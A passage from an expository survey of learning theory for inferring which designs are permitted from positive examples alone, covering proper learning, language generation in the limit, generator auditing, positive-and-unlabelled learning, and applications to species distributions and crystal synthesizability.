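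Ben-David and colleagues illustrate this with three items, 0, 1 and 2, and two candidates, {0, 1} and {0, 2}. Suppose every example is 0. The closure rule accepts only 0. If 1 is permitted, it is probably rare among permitted items, or it would have appeared, so rejecting it adds little error. A proper learner must choose one of the two candidates, so it also accepts either 1 or 2. If the forbidden one makes up half of the distribution, a learner that chooses by coin toss has an error of at least 50% half the time.

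In 1987 Natarajan settled a stricter version of the problem, in which a proper learner must never accept a forbidden item. Learning is possible in this version only if the closure of every possible sample is one of the candidates. Natarajan conjectured that this condition remains necessary even when the learner may make a few false positives. In June 2026 Ben-David and colleagues refuted the conjecture with a collection of {1}, {2} and every set of the form {1, 2, i}, where i is 3 or more.

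If the examples include both 1 and 2 but nothing else, their closure is {1, 2}, which is not a candidate. The true set must have a third member, but the examples don't show which one. The learner can pick i at random from, say, 1,000 numbers and answer {1, 2, i}. Each wrong number has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of being picked, so the expected false-positive error is at most 0.1%. Leaving out the real third member usually adds little error too, since it would probably have appeared if it were common. If a number above 2 has appeared, it identifies the whole set, and if only 1 or only 2 has appeared, the learner can answer {1} or {2}.

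The random choice works by spreading the risk so that no single mistake is likely to matter, although it gives no information about the true third member.

Ben-David and colleagues showed that the general case depends on this trick. They proved that a collection is properly learnable from positive examples if and only if it has finite VC dimension and a property they call *uniform exterior separability*. This property requires that for any small fraction η, there is a number M such that every possible sample has a list of M candidates that all contain it. Each design outside the sample's closure must appear in at most a fraction η of the list. A learner that picks from the list at random then accepts any given forbidden design with probability at most η, and the finite VC dimension ensures that it doesn't miss too many permitted designs. The collection {0, 1} and {0, 2} fails because, when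 the sample is 0, every candidate contains either 1 or 2, so one of them appears in at least half of any list.

For the collection that refuted the conjecture, the learner doesn't need a random number generator. It can use the number of 1s in its sample as i, since this count varies enough from one sample to the next. Other collections need real randomness. *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* (Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra, November 2026) showed that the standard axioms of mathematics (ZFC) do not always settle whether a collection has a deterministic proper learner. If those axioms are consistent, there is a collection of VC dimension 2 for which nobody can prove from them that such a learner exists, or that it doesn't.

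Their construction uses an enormous infinite set A and a separate list of numbered markers. Each candidate is either a single item or A plus one marker. A learner that has seen two different members of A knows that the true set is A plus a marker, but not which marker. A deterministic learner must vary its choice of marker with the sample. But if A is large enough, it has an infinite subset within which all samples of a given size, without repeats, lead to the same marker or to a single-item answer that misses almost everything. An adversary can then draw the examples from that subset and make the learner's marker the forbidden one.

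The result has no direct consequences for engineering, because the problem arises only for design spaces far larger than the list of all designs describable in a finite text. For any design space no larger than that list, if the collection meets the two conditions above and the closure of each individual example is a candidate, a deterministic proper learner can learn the collection.

### What the closure rule does with C and D

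If every set of battery chemistries is a candidate, the closure of A and B contains only A and B, so the rule rejects both C, which catches fire, and D, which does not. The rule is safe because it treats a design as forbidden unless the examples require accepting it. This is sensible for someone who mainly wants to avoid fires, but it doesn't separate C from D.

Stronger assumptions can make the closure larger, but they can also make it dangerous by letting in forbidden designs. Suppose an engineer assumes batteries with the same electrolyte are either all permitted or all forbidden. C has the same electrolyte as A, but D doesn't share an electrolyte with either recorded chemistry. The closure now contains C, which is actually forbidden, and still excludes D, which is actually permitted. The rule gets both chemistries wrong because the true permitted set was not among the candidates.

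Similarly, many of the blends that Cadena and Merlo made from two feasible stellarator shapes were infeasible. Anyone who assumed that every such blend is feasible would have accepted them.

A learner can satisfy a PAC guarantee and still fail completely to recognise D, because the error depends on how common each design is. In the fire world, the exploration rates of A, B, C and D are 7, 3, 2 and 0 a month. If these rates set the overall distribution, C has a weight of 2/12 and D a weight of zero. Accepting C would then add about 17% to the error, but rejecting D adds nothing. In the neglect world, C is permitted but nobody tries it, so its weight is also zero. A learner that accepts only A and B therefore has zero error in both worlds, even though it wrongly rejects D in both and C in the neglect world.

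### Why real catalogues are harder than the theorems

Gold's model and the PAC model both assume that every example is truly permitted. A catalogue that includes batteries which turn toxic after fifteen years violates this assumption, and the closure rule is very sensitive to such errors. If the safe range is 0°C to 50°C and the catalogue contains one battery that runs at 80°C and has not yet failed, the rule accepts everything up to 80°C.

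The models also assume that the examples have no selective gaps. In Gold's game, the teacher must eventually show every permitted item, but D may never enter the catalogue. In the PAC model, permitted designs must appear among the examples in the same proportions as in later tests of the learner. According to *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Examples*, most work that supplements positive examples with unlabelled ones relies on this kind of assumption or on knowing in advance what proportion of cases are positive.

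Real catalogues give a learner less information than either model does. The impossibility results therefore still apply to any method that must handle gaps as well as fair samples, but the guarantees do not. Suppose again that batteries are safe from 0°C to 50°C, but that the laboratories supplying the catalogue cannot test above 30°C. After 199 records, the formula 2/(n + 1) gives an expected miss rate of at most 1% for further batteries from the same laboratories. But if half of the safe batteries that customers ask about run above 30°C, the closure rule will reject at least half of them, even after a million records.

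## Is producing new permitted designs easier than learning what is permitted?

An engineer who wants a new battery needs only one more permitted design, not a complete account of which batteries are permitted. Learning theorists have studied this goal since 2024 and have shown that a learner can reach it even for many collections of candidate sets on which Gold's learner fails. But the new designs may all come from a narrow part of the permitted set, and positive examples are often not enough to check whether a generator makes mistakes.

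### Generating without identifying

*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) keeps most of the rules of Gold's game, with an adversary as the teacher, but changes the learner's task. After each example, the learner proposes an item it has not yet seen instead of guessing the whole set. The learner *generates in the limit* if, after some finite number of steps, all its proposals belong to the true set. As before, nobody tells the learner whether its answers are right. Every candidate set must be infinite, because otherwise the learner could run out of new members to propose.

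They proved that a learner can do this for every *countable* collection, meaning one whose candidates can go on a numbered list. If each candidate has a finite written description, the collection is countable, so the theorem covers any permitted set that someone could specify in a document. Li and Zhang (2026), in *GenLimitLib*, have since written the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

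Suppose the permitted sizes for a battery pack are the multiples of some unknown number of cells, plus finitely many other sizes. No learner can identify every set of this kind. If all sizes are permitted, any finite list of examples also fits a smaller candidate, consisting of those examples and the even numbers, so the set of all sizes has no tell-tale. The closure contains only sizes the learner has already seen, because for any size j that has not appeared, the examples also fit a candidate without j, namely the sizes seen so far plus the multiples of j + 1.

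Generating from this collection is nevertheless easy. The learner takes the two largest sizes it has seen and adds the gap between them to the larger one. Suppose the permitted sizes are the multiples of 6, plus 10 and 25. After seeing 10, 12 and 25, the learner proposes 25 + 13 = 38, which is forbidden. After also seeing 30 and 48, it proposes 48 + 18 = 66, which is permitted. Every permitted size above 25 is a multiple of 6, so once the two largest sizes seen are both above 25, every proposal is a multiple of 6. The learner never needs to work out that the number is 6, or which sizes are the exceptions.

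### How the learner retreats to smaller sets

At step t, Kleinberg and Mullainathan's general algorithm looks at the first t candidates on the list and discards any that don't contain every example seen so far. It calls a remaining candidate *critical* if it lies inside every remaining candidate earlier on the list. It then picks the last critical candidate and proposes the smallest member of that candidate that has not yet come up.

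For example, suppose candidate 1 is all pack sizes, candidate 2 is the multiples of 2, candidate 3 is the multiples of 3, and so on. The permitted sizes are the even numbers.

| Step | Size revealed | Candidates that still fit | Set the learner uses | Proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1 | All sizes | 1 (forbidden) |
| 2 | 16 | 1, 2 | Multiples of 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 40 | 1, 2 | Multiples of 2 | 4 |
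| 4 | 32 | 1, 2, 4 | Multiples of 4 | 12 |
| 5 | 6 | 1, 2 | Multiples of 2 | 10 |

At step 4 the learner uses the wrong set, but this does no harm because every multiple of 4 is even. A learner that used the first candidate that fits would stay with "all sizes" forever, since no even number contradicts it, and would keep proposing odd sizes.

The same reasoning works for any numbered list. Only finitely many candidates come before the true set, and the learner discards any of them that lacks a permitted design when that design appears. After the last of these discards, all the earlier candidates that remain contain the true set, so the true set is critical and stays critical. Any critical candidate further down the list is a subset of the true set. Once the learner has looked far enough down the list, it therefore uses either the true set or part of it.

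In Gold's game, the learner fails because positive examples cannot correct a guess that is too large. A learner that only has to produce new permitted designs can avoid this problem by guessing a set that is too small, since a smaller set still supplies them.

### Safe proposals may cover very little

Guessing too small can also leave most permitted designs unproposed. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dense Language Generation Made Simple*, give an example in which candidate i contains the sizes from 1 to i and every size from 2ⁱ upwards. All sizes are permitted, and the adversary reveals them in order. At each step, the algorithm falls back to the newest candidate and proposes its first unseen member, so its proposals are 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. After seeing packs with 1 to 10 cells, it proposes one with 1,024 cells rather than 11. It will only ever propose 19 of the first million sizes.

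Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas asked in *On the Limits of Language Generation* whether a better algorithm could avoid this. In their version, the examples are drawn at random from the permitted set. A generator is *consistent* if the chance that it can produce anything forbidden or already seen falls to zero as examples accumulate. It has *breadth* if the chance that it can produce every unseen permitted item rises to one. They proved that for most collections no training method can achieve both, at least for a large class of generators that includes models producing text one token at a time. Roughly, this is because a generator with both properties would describe the permitted set, so a program that could work out the generator's possible outputs could identify the set, which is usually impossible.

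A generator can still cover a good share of the permitted set. In *Density Measures for Language Generation*, Kleinberg and Wei (2025) list the permitted items in a fixed order, such as order of importance, and measure the share of the first n items that the generator produces. The *lower density* is the lowest level to which this share keeps returning as n grows. It is zero for the original algorithm in the pack-size example, but they found an algorithm that always keeps it above a fixed positive level.

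The best possible guarantee is one half, because an adversary can reveal about half of the important items before the generator produces them. Cai and colleagues reach this figure by changing the original algorithm to consider another candidate only after its current set has remained consistent with a long run of examples. If the adversary must fix the order of examples in advance, the generator can use random choices to raise the best guarantee to 1 − 1/e, or about 63%.

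Half of all permitted designs would be more than enough for most engineering purposes, but the guarantee still allows a generator to omit a whole kind of design. For example, a generator that proposed every even pack size and no odd ones would have a lower density of one half. Such omissions matter to anyone who uses a generator's output to judge what is permitted. A careful generator may never propose chemistry D, the safe one that nobody has tried, because some candidate that fits the catalogue excludes it.

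### How long the mistakes can last

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem gives no bound on the number of steps before the mistakes stop. Li, Raman and Tewari (2026), in *No-Regret Language Generation*, consider the collection of all permitted sets that leave out only finitely many designs. This collection is countable, so some learner generates from it in the limit. But for any learner and any number of steps, say 1,000, some set in the collection contains all the examples so far and none of the 1,000 proposals, so an engineer who stops there has no guarantee that even one proposal is permitted.

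Kleinberg and Mullainathan showed that if the number of candidates is finite, a fixed number of examples is enough to produce new permitted designs, whichever candidate is true. Suppose two infinite candidates have exactly 1,000 designs in common. If the examples are those 1,000 designs, any new proposal belongs to at most one candidate and may be forbidden. With one more example, the learner knows which candidate is true, so it needs 1,001 examples in the worst case.

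This number can be enormous, even for simple kinds of set. In a paper also titled *Language Generation in the Limit*, Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026) studied sets of strings defined by context-free grammars, systems of rewriting rules like those used to describe the syntax of programming languages. They proved that no program can calculate a sufficient number of examples for every pair of such grammars that each produce infinitely many strings. For any computer program, they can construct two grammars that share exactly 2ᵗ strings if the program halts after t steps. A method for calculating a sufficient number of examples could therefore be used to determine whether any given program ever halts, which Alan Turing showed to be impossible.

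*Regular languages* are a simpler kind of set, which a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise. For m candidate languages over a two-letter alphabet, each recognised by a machine with s states, 2^(sᵐ) examples are enough. For three candidates with ten states each, that is 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Some families of candidates need nearly that many. In these worst cases, the adversary first reveals everything that the candidates have in common. Far fewer examples may be enough in an ordinary sample, but nobody can rely on that without an assumption about how the examples were chosen.

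Li and colleagues allow mistakes to continue as long as they are rare. They imagine designs grouped into families of 1, 2, 3 and more members, with at most one forbidden design in each. No learner can guarantee that its mistakes will ever stop, because each new family may contain another forbidden design. But it can propose one design from the first family it uses, two from a larger family, three from a still larger one, and so on. After 100 families it has made 5,050 proposals, at most 100 of them wrong, and the share of mistakes keeps falling as it continues.

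Not every collection allows this. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) proved in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* that for any error rate above zero, there is a collection for which a learner can keep its long-run share of mistakes down to that rate but no lower. There are also collections for which a learner may never make a valid proposal. One is the collection of every infinite set of designs. The adversary only has to avoid revealing anything the learner has already proposed, and the revealed designs then form a candidate that contains none of the proposals. Such collections are too large to put on a numbered list, so they don't contradict Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem. But they show that generation, like identification, is impossible for a learner that assumes nothing about the permitted set.

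### Can an auditor tell whether a generator is safe?

A learner that has stopped making mistakes usually cannot tell that it has. *Query Feedback and Teaching for Stable and Certifiable Language Generation* (Mansouri, Pour and colleagues, 2026) defines a stricter goal, in which the learner must eventually certify its output. It may certify only if everything it might now produce belongs to every candidate that fits the examples, that is, if its whole output lies inside the closure. The paper proves that this is strictly harder than settling on one valid set of outputs. In the collection made up of multiples and a few exceptions, the closure never contains a new size, so the learner that adds the gap between the two largest sizes can never certify its output, even though it will eventually be right every time.

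Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, studied whether an outside auditor can detect that a language model makes errors, treating true statements as the target set and false ones as errors. In design terms, the auditor sees the permitted designs one at a time and may ask whether the generator can produce any particular design. After each example, the auditor judges whether the generator ever produces a design outside the permitted set. The auditor succeeds if these judgments eventually settle on the right answer for every generator and every order of examples.

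They proved that, for a countable collection, this is possible exactly when the collection is identifiable in the limit. They did so by reducing each task to the other.

If a learner can identify the permitted set, the auditor runs that learner alongside the audit. At step t, the auditor searches the first t designs in the design space for one that the generator can produce but that is outside the learner's current guess. Once the guess is right, a safe generator always passes, and an unsafe one fails as soon as the search reaches a forbidden design that it can produce.

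Conversely, suppose a successful auditor exists. A learner can then have each candidate set audited as if it were a generator's output, and guess the first candidate that fits the examples and is currently passing its audit. A candidate that lacks some permitted design stops fitting when that design appears. A candidate that contains all the permitted designs and some forbidden ones always fits, so positive examples cannot show that it is too large, but it eventually fails its audit. The true set eventually passes for good, so the learner identifies it.

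An audit can fail even when at most one design on an infinite list is forbidden. Suppose the generator can produce every design on the list, so it is safe only if none is forbidden. An adversary withholds design 1 and reveals others until the auditor declares the generator unsafe, which must eventually happen because design 1 may really be forbidden. The adversary then reveals design 1 and does the same with the next unseen design, and so on. Every design eventually appears, so none was forbidden, yet the auditor has wrongly declared the generator unsafe infinitely many times. Generating permitted designs is easier, because a learner that always proposes a higher-numbered design than its last can propose the forbidden one at most once.

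A learner can identify the set of multiples of an unknown number, so by Karbasi and colleagues' theorem an auditor can succeed in this case. They mistakenly include it among the cases where auditing is impossible.

Auditing becomes possible for every countable collection if every item in the design space eventually appears with a label saying whether it is permitted. The auditor declares the generator unsafe if it can produce any design labelled as forbidden so far, and safe otherwise. If the generator is unsafe, one of its forbidden designs eventually appears with its label, and the verdict is right from then on. The method does not use the labels on permitted designs.

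A company auditing a battery generator may never be able to determine from a longer list of successful batteries whether the generator can produce forbidden designs, however much computing power the company has. A record of one forbidden design that the generator can produce is enough to show that it is unsafe. But even with labels, a verdict of "safe" remains provisional, because the next label may identify such a design.

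The theorem concerns whether a generator *ever* leaves the permitted set. An auditor who can build and test the generator's proposals can answer the easier question of whether it does so often. If 1% of its output is forbidden, reliable tests of 300 random proposals will find at least one forbidden design about 95% of the time. If only one in a million is forbidden, the same 300 tests will almost certainly find none. Karbasi and colleagues leave open whether auditing becomes easier in their model if the auditor only has to detect error rates above a chosen threshold.

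### When some permitted designs never appear

So far we have assumed that every permitted design eventually appears among the examples, but chemistry D never does. Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration*, let the adversary choose any infinite part of the true set and reveal only that part. *Flood and Harvest* (2026), which applies this model to mathematics, calls the revealed part the "literature", meaning the valuable statements that people have written down. A catalogue of designs is similar, although it is finite.

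The original algorithm can fail badly when some permitted designs never appear as examples. Suppose the permitted pack sizes are the even numbers, but only multiples of 4 ever appear, in increasing order. Candidate 1 is the multiples of 4 plus all the odd numbers, and candidate 2 is the even numbers. No multiple of 4 contradicts candidate 1, and candidate 2 is not a subset of it, so the algorithm uses candidate 1 forever. It proposes 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on, all of which are forbidden. If every permitted size eventually appeared, the size 2 would have ruled out candidate 1.

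Kleinberg and Wei proved that generation is still possible for every countable collection. Their algorithm uses the designs that several candidates share, rather than a single candidate. In the example, candidates 1 and 2 share only the multiples of 4, all of which are permitted. Cai and colleagues get the same guarantee by adding every overlap of finitely many candidates to the list and running their patient algorithm on the expanded list.

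The learner is now safe, but it never proposes 2, 6 or 10, which are permitted sizes of a kind nobody has recorded. Kleinberg and Wei's density result gives the general limit. If the revealed part has lower density α in the permitted set, their algorithm achieves at least α/2, and no algorithm can guarantee more. For example, if the records eventually cover 10% of the permitted designs, the best guarantee is 5%. If they cover a vanishing share, the result guarantees no positive density.

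With uncountable collections, even one missing design can matter. Bai, Panigrahi and Zhang (2025) number the designs with the integers. In a simple case of their construction, the permitted set either contains design 0 and every design above some unknown number, or lacks design 0 and contains every negative design. In both cases, any other design may be permitted or forbidden. If every permitted design eventually appears, the learner can propose negative designs until it sees design 0, then switch to higher and higher positive ones. If the adversary may leave out one permitted design, it can leave out design 0, and they proved that no learner can then succeed.

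They also showed that gaps in the record do not matter if a learner is always right after a fixed number of examples, whatever their order. Any finite run of examples from an incomplete record could also be the start of a complete one, so the learner must be right after the same number of examples in both cases.

Auditing fails much more easily. There are only 16 possible permitted sets for the four battery chemistries, so an auditor could succeed if every permitted chemistry eventually appeared in the catalogue. But a generator that offers A, B and C is unsafe in the fire world and safe in the neglect world. Both worlds produce the same catalogue, so an auditor with no other evidence will be wrong in one of them.

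## Does it help to have a list of candidates that nobody has labelled?

A battery firm can list every cell its factory could assemble, and chemists can generate thousands of plausible compounds by computer, without knowing which of them are permitted. A program that learns from such an unlabelled list and a record of positive examples is doing *positive and unlabelled learning*. With the list, a program can in principle learn many more permitted sets, but only if we also assume something about how people chose what to build.

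### What the list adds

The chance that a candidate with description x appears in the catalogue is e(x) times the chance that it is permitted. Because the list lets us count candidates, e(x) is now a probability rather than a monthly rate. The chance that a candidate with description x is permitted can be anywhere from 0 to 1, because two cells with the same description may differ in ways the description leaves out.

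Imagine a list of 35,000 possible cells with chemistry A, 30,000 with B, 500 with C and 500 with D. People built 700 of the A cells and 300 of the B cells, or 2% and 1%. Perhaps all the A cells are permitted and people built 2% of them. Perhaps only 2% are permitted and people built every one. These explanations, among many others, fit equally well:

| Possible explanation | Permitted A cells | Share of these built | Permitted B cells | Share of these built |
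|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything is permitted | 35,000 | 2% | 30,000 | 1% |
| People built a constant share | 35,000 | 2% | 15,000 | 2% |
| People favoured A | 20,000 | 3.5% | 30,000 | 1% |
| People built everything permitted | 700 | 100% | 300 | 100% |

The list provides a denominator, which the catalogue lacked. It establishes that at least 2% of A cells and at least 1% of B cells are permitted. For C and D the lower bound is zero, so anywhere from none to all of those cells could be permitted.

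### Assuming a constant chance of being recorded

Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, assume that every permitted candidate has the same chance c of being recorded. They call this "selected completely at random". The chance of being recorded is then c times the chance of being permitted, and dividing by c gives their formula:

P(permitted | x) = P(recorded | x) / c.

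An ordinary classifier trained to separate recorded designs from unlabelled ones can learn P(recorded | x). Even if c is unknown, its scores rank designs correctly and show that an A cell is twice as likely to be permitted as a B cell.

To estimate c, Elkan and Noto average the classifier's output over recorded designs held out of training. All of these are permitted, so if the description determines whether a design is permitted, the output for each should equal c. In a test on artificial data with c set to 20%, they estimated 19.3% from only 20 labelled examples. But the estimate is too low if some descriptions fit both permitted and forbidden designs. If c is really 2%, only half of the B cells are permitted, and the average over the 1,000 recorded batteries is 1.7%. Dividing the 2% output for A cells by 1.7% gives a 118% probability that an A cell is permitted.

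The method also needs a single list of candidates with the built designs marked. If the catalogue and the list come from separate sources, nobody can count what share of the candidates people built. Elkan and Noto note that the permitted share is then not identifiable, even under their assumption.

They developed the method for a database of proteins that carry signals across cell membranes, and their unlabelled candidates were records from a general protein database. Curators may overlook proteins more or less at random, but engineers rarely choose designs at random. Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence*, say that the assumption of random selection is "seldom met in practice".

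The method fails badly for chemistry D. Nobody built any of the 500 D cells, so the formula divides zero by 2% and gives them no chance of being permitted. If all 500 were permitted and each had a 2% chance of being recorded, the probability of an empty record would be about 1 in 24,000. The method therefore implies that at least some D cells are almost certainly forbidden, when in fact nobody had considered any of them. A laboratory could make the assumption true by choosing at random which cells on the list to build, but it would then also learn which ones failed.

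### Knowing how many designs are permitted, or where

*Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) surveys other facts that would determine c, such as the overall share of permitted candidates. If we know that 50,000 of the 65,000 A and B cells are permitted, and 1,000 of those are recorded, then c is 1,000/50,000, or 2%.

To know this about designs, someone would probably have to test a random sample of the list, which would also supply negative examples. Knowing the total is also enough only if the recording rate is constant. For example, two rows of the table have exactly 50,000 permitted cells, but one permits all the A cells and half of the B cells, while the other permits all the B cells and 57% of the A cells.

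Knowing a region where every candidate is permitted would also be enough. If all A cells are permitted, c must be 2%, the share of them that people built. People built 1% of the B cells, so half of the B cells are permitted. This again assumes that people build the same share of permitted cells in every region. Engineers are surest about the kinds of design they build most, so the rate is probably higher in a region known to be permitted than elsewhere. If every cell is permitted, as in the first row, this method wrongly rejects 15,000 B cells.

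Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, observe that the usual assumptions for estimating c all attribute missing labels to a low recording rate as far as possible, and only then to a shortage of positives. For designs, this means assuming that the share of permitted designs is as large as a constant recording rate allows, which is a risky default where fires are a concern.

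### When designers choose what to try

If people record some kinds of design more often than others, but we know the rate for each kind, we can still divide the number of records by the rate, as with the hospital that has a fixed testing protocol. At a rate of 2%, each recorded design stands for 50 permitted ones. Bekker and colleagues prove that weighting the records this way gives an unbiased estimate of a classifier's error.

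When the rates are unknown, as they usually are, Bekker and colleagues require e(x) to depend on fewer attributes than permission does. For example, if firms choose which cells to build purely by size, all permitted cells of the same size have the same chance of being recorded. One can then apply the constant-rate method to each size separately, although this still requires a way to determine c for each size.

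Weng and Engelhard (2026), in *When are time-to-event models a waste of time?*, tested how much this restriction matters. They simulated 4,000 patients with four attributes, two that governed whether a patient would ever develop a disease and two that governed how soon it would be diagnosed. Half of the patients had the disease or would develop it, and for half of these the study ended before the diagnosis. They scored each method by the probability that it ranks a random positive patient above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5.

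A model that specified which two attributes affected diagnosis scored 0.90, as high as a model trained on the true answers. The same model without this restriction scored 0.57 on average and varied widely between runs. A model that assumed a constant diagnosis rate scored 0.83, and treating every undiagnosed patient as healthy scored 0.81. The unrestricted model did badly because swapping disease risk and diagnosis rate doesn't change their product, so the fit stays the same. In many runs, the part of the model meant to describe diagnosis had learned the disease risk instead. When diagnosis did not depend on the attributes, the unrestricted model scored only 0.24.

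The restriction is hard to defend for designs, because a property such as a flammable electrolyte affects both e(x) and permission. The restriction is more plausible for properties the designers could not have known, such as one that only a recent simulator can calculate.

Estimated rates can also be wrong. According to *PUe* (2026), existing methods can produce rates near 1 for labelled examples and near 0 for unlabelled ones. Such rates fit any catalogue perfectly but don't show which of the remaining candidates are permitted.

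Kumagai and colleagues attach a confidence score to each recorded example so that they don't have to estimate rates without help. The score is the probability that a case with that description is positive. If an engineer judges that half of all cells like a recorded B cell are permitted, the 1% recording figure implies that 2% of the permitted ones are recorded. The method can still learn the best ranking from inaccurate scores if they put cases in the right order. But it assumes, as other methods for biased records do, that e(x) is above zero for almost every positive case. Chemistry D violates this assumption, and there are no recorded D cells for an engineer to score.

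### How long the list must be

According to learning theory, unlabelled candidates can help if the recorded designs are a random sample of the permitted ones and the true permitted set belongs to a known collection of sets. With unlabelled candidates, a learner can learn half-planes, which no learner can learn from positive examples alone.

The earlier counterexample used 10,000 batteries on a circle, with half of the probability on a single forbidden one. That battery appears about 50 times in a random list of 100 designs, but never among the recorded designs. A learner can use this difference by choosing, from the half-planes that contain every recorded design, the one that contains the fewest listed designs. The same rule works for any collection of sets with finite VC dimension.

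Mansouri and Ben-David prove in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Examples* that, however many positive examples the learner has, the list must contain at least a constant times (h + log(1/δ))/ε designs to reach error ε with failure probability δ. Here h is the collection's *claw number*, the largest h for which there are arbitrarily large groups of designs where sets in the collection can leave out any h members and keep the rest. Half-planes have a claw number of 1, because a line can cut off any one of a group of points on a circle, but not every pair. Temperature ranges have a claw number of 0. Positive examples alone are enough to learn a collection exactly when its claw number is 0.

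They also bound how many more positive examples the learner needs when the records are biased. Let r be the smallest ratio between a region's share of the recorded designs and its share of the permitted ones. The number of examples needed grows in proportion to 1/r, so if people record some region at a hundredth of its proper share, the learner may need 100 times as many. If people never record that region, r is zero and the guarantee no longer holds. Their method can tolerate such a gap if the collection ties the missing designs to recorded ones, because it only needs examples from regions where two sets in the collection differ.

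All this assumes that some set in the collection is exactly right. Otherwise, a learner that does not know the permitted share can do very badly. In Mansouri and Ben-David's proof, every design has the same description. Either 10% or 90% of the designs are permitted, and the recorded and listed designs look the same in both cases. The lowest possible error is 10%, which comes from rejecting everything in the first case and accepting everything in the second. Any learner that has to decide from the data will have an error of 90% in one of the two cases.

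### When the list does not match reality

A computer-generated list of batteries may contain thousands of cells that no customer would ever consider. Lee and colleagues allow for such a mismatch in their 2025 *smoothed analysis*. They write D for the distribution of the list and D* for the true distribution, on which they judge the learner. They assume known constants σ, above 0 and at most 1, and q, at least 1, such that for every measurable set S of designs

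D*(S) ≤ (1/σ) · D(S)^(1/q).

With σ = 1/2 and q = 1, a kind of design that makes up 1% of the list can make up at most 2% of the true distribution. With q = 2, the limit is 20%. Any design with probability zero under D must also have probability zero under D*, but the list may also contain irrelevant designs, which have probability zero under D* but not under D.

Under this assumption, a learner can learn any collection with finite VC dimension V from positive examples and an unlabelled list. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of positive examples that suffices is proportional to (V + log(1/δ))/(εσ)^(2q), and so is the number of listed candidates. For an error ε of 10% and σ = 1/2, dividing by (εσ)^(2q) multiplies both numbers by 400 if q = 1 and by 160,000 if q = 2.

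Choosing the set with the fewest listed designs is no longer enough, because irrelevant designs can distort the choice. Lee and colleagues repeat the choice about 1/ε times, each time concentrating on the region where the previous set might be wrong. They then accept only the designs that belong to every chosen set.

The assumption limits how D and D* can differ, but it still requires the positive examples to be a random sample from the permitted part of D*, so it does not allow for designers' choices. If D* describes the batteries that people try, chemistry D has no weight, and wrongly rejecting it does not increase the error. If D* describes the batteries that customers could use, chemistry D has some weight, but then the catalogue is not a random sample of the permitted batteries.

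### Sites that nobody has visited

Ecologists who cannot tell an unsuitable site from an unvisited one usually compare their sightings with other points on the map, called background points or *pseudo-absences*. These points act as the unlabelled list. *Plotting receiver operating characteristic and precision–recall curves from presence and background data* explains that ecologists tend to report a relative index of suitability because the probability that the species is present is hard to estimate.

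*The Effects of Sampling Bias and Model Complexity on the Predictive Performance* examined models of where tree ferns grow in New Zealand. One set of records came from herbarium specimens, and a much larger set came from ecological surveys clustered in certain areas. The models corrected for uneven sampling with a map of how heavily botanists had collected in each place. This correction helped considerably, but false presence and false absence rates were still around 20%, and the errors were worst in particular regions. The smaller herbarium set produced more accurate maps because it was less biased.

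Ecologists still disagree about where to put pseudo-absences. *Contemporary Anopheles vector species distribution in Scotland*, a study of mosquitoes that can carry malaria, used ten for each sighting and placed more of them where people seemed to have looked hardest. It inferred this effort from the density of sightings, which also depends on where the mosquitoes live. *Identifying Priority Habitat for Conservation of the Australian Bustard Under Climate Change* also adjusted for survey effort, but placed its pseudo-absences only in the half of the study area whose conditions least resembled those at known sightings. A model trained on these points will learn that unfamiliar habitat is unsuitable because the researchers labelled it that way. The equivalent for batteries would be to label D forbidden because it resembles neither A nor B.

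*A National‐Scale Assessment of Bare‐Nosed Wombat (Vombatus ursinus) Distribution Patterns* concludes that models built without true absence data remain limited even after such corrections. WomSAT, the wombat recording scheme that supplied data for the study, has begun to collect them.

### Crystals that nobody has made

Materials scientists have databases of crystals that laboratories have made, and much longer lists of crystals that exist only as calculations. They want to know which of the calculated crystals a laboratory could make, including those no chemist has tried to make.

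Jang, Gu and colleagues (2020), in *Structure-Based Synthesizability Prediction of Crystals Using Partially Supervised Learning*, treated the crystals already made as positive and the rest as unlabelled. They trained a neural network many times, each time with a different random selection of the unlabelled crystals as negatives, and averaged the scores. The method recognised 87.4% of 9,356 known crystals they had held back. When they trained it only on records up to the end of 2014, it recognised 86.2% of the crystals first reported in the following five years. Of the 100 supposedly hypothetical crystals with the highest scores, 71 had already been made, according to the literature.

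The 71 crystals are good evidence that high scores are informative. The recognition rates are weaker evidence, since a model that accepted every crystal would score 100%. Bekker and Davis note that even under the constant-rate assumption, such data show what share of the positives a model finds, but don't directly show how many of its positive answers are right. Chemists had also chosen to make the later crystals, so a model could do well on the test partly by predicting chemists' habits, not just what is possible. A low score may mean only that a crystal is unlike those chemists usually attempt.

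In *Accurate prediction of synthesizability and precursors of 3D crystal structures via large language models*, Song and colleagues (2025) report 98.6% accuracy at separating crystals that laboratories can make from those they cannot. Their positive examples were about 70,000 known crystals, and their negative examples were 80,000 theoretical crystals to which an earlier positive-and-unlabelled model had given very low scores. If that model had wrongly rejected a crystal that chemists could make, the new model would have learned the mistake, and repeating that mistake would have counted as a correct answer in the test.

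## When is the absence of a design evidence that it was ruled out?

Engineers often infer correctly that a missing design was ruled out. If hundreds of firms know about a cheap, well-studied battery chemistry and none sells it, something is probably wrong with it. The two-world argument doesn't contradict this, because it relies on a world in which nobody ever tries the missing chemistry. When people have had a real chance to build a design, its absence is evidence that it was ruled out, and we can calculate how strong that evidence is.

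### From a missing entry to a probability

Before opening the catalogue, an engineer estimates the probability that a certain kind of battery is forbidden as q. The catalogue covers n occasions on which somebody chose what to build. If the kind is permitted, each occasion has a chance r of adding a battery of that kind to the catalogue.

A forbidden kind is certain to be missing. A permitted kind is missing only if all n opportunities pass it by, which has probability (1 − r)ⁿ if they are independent. Bayes' rule then gives

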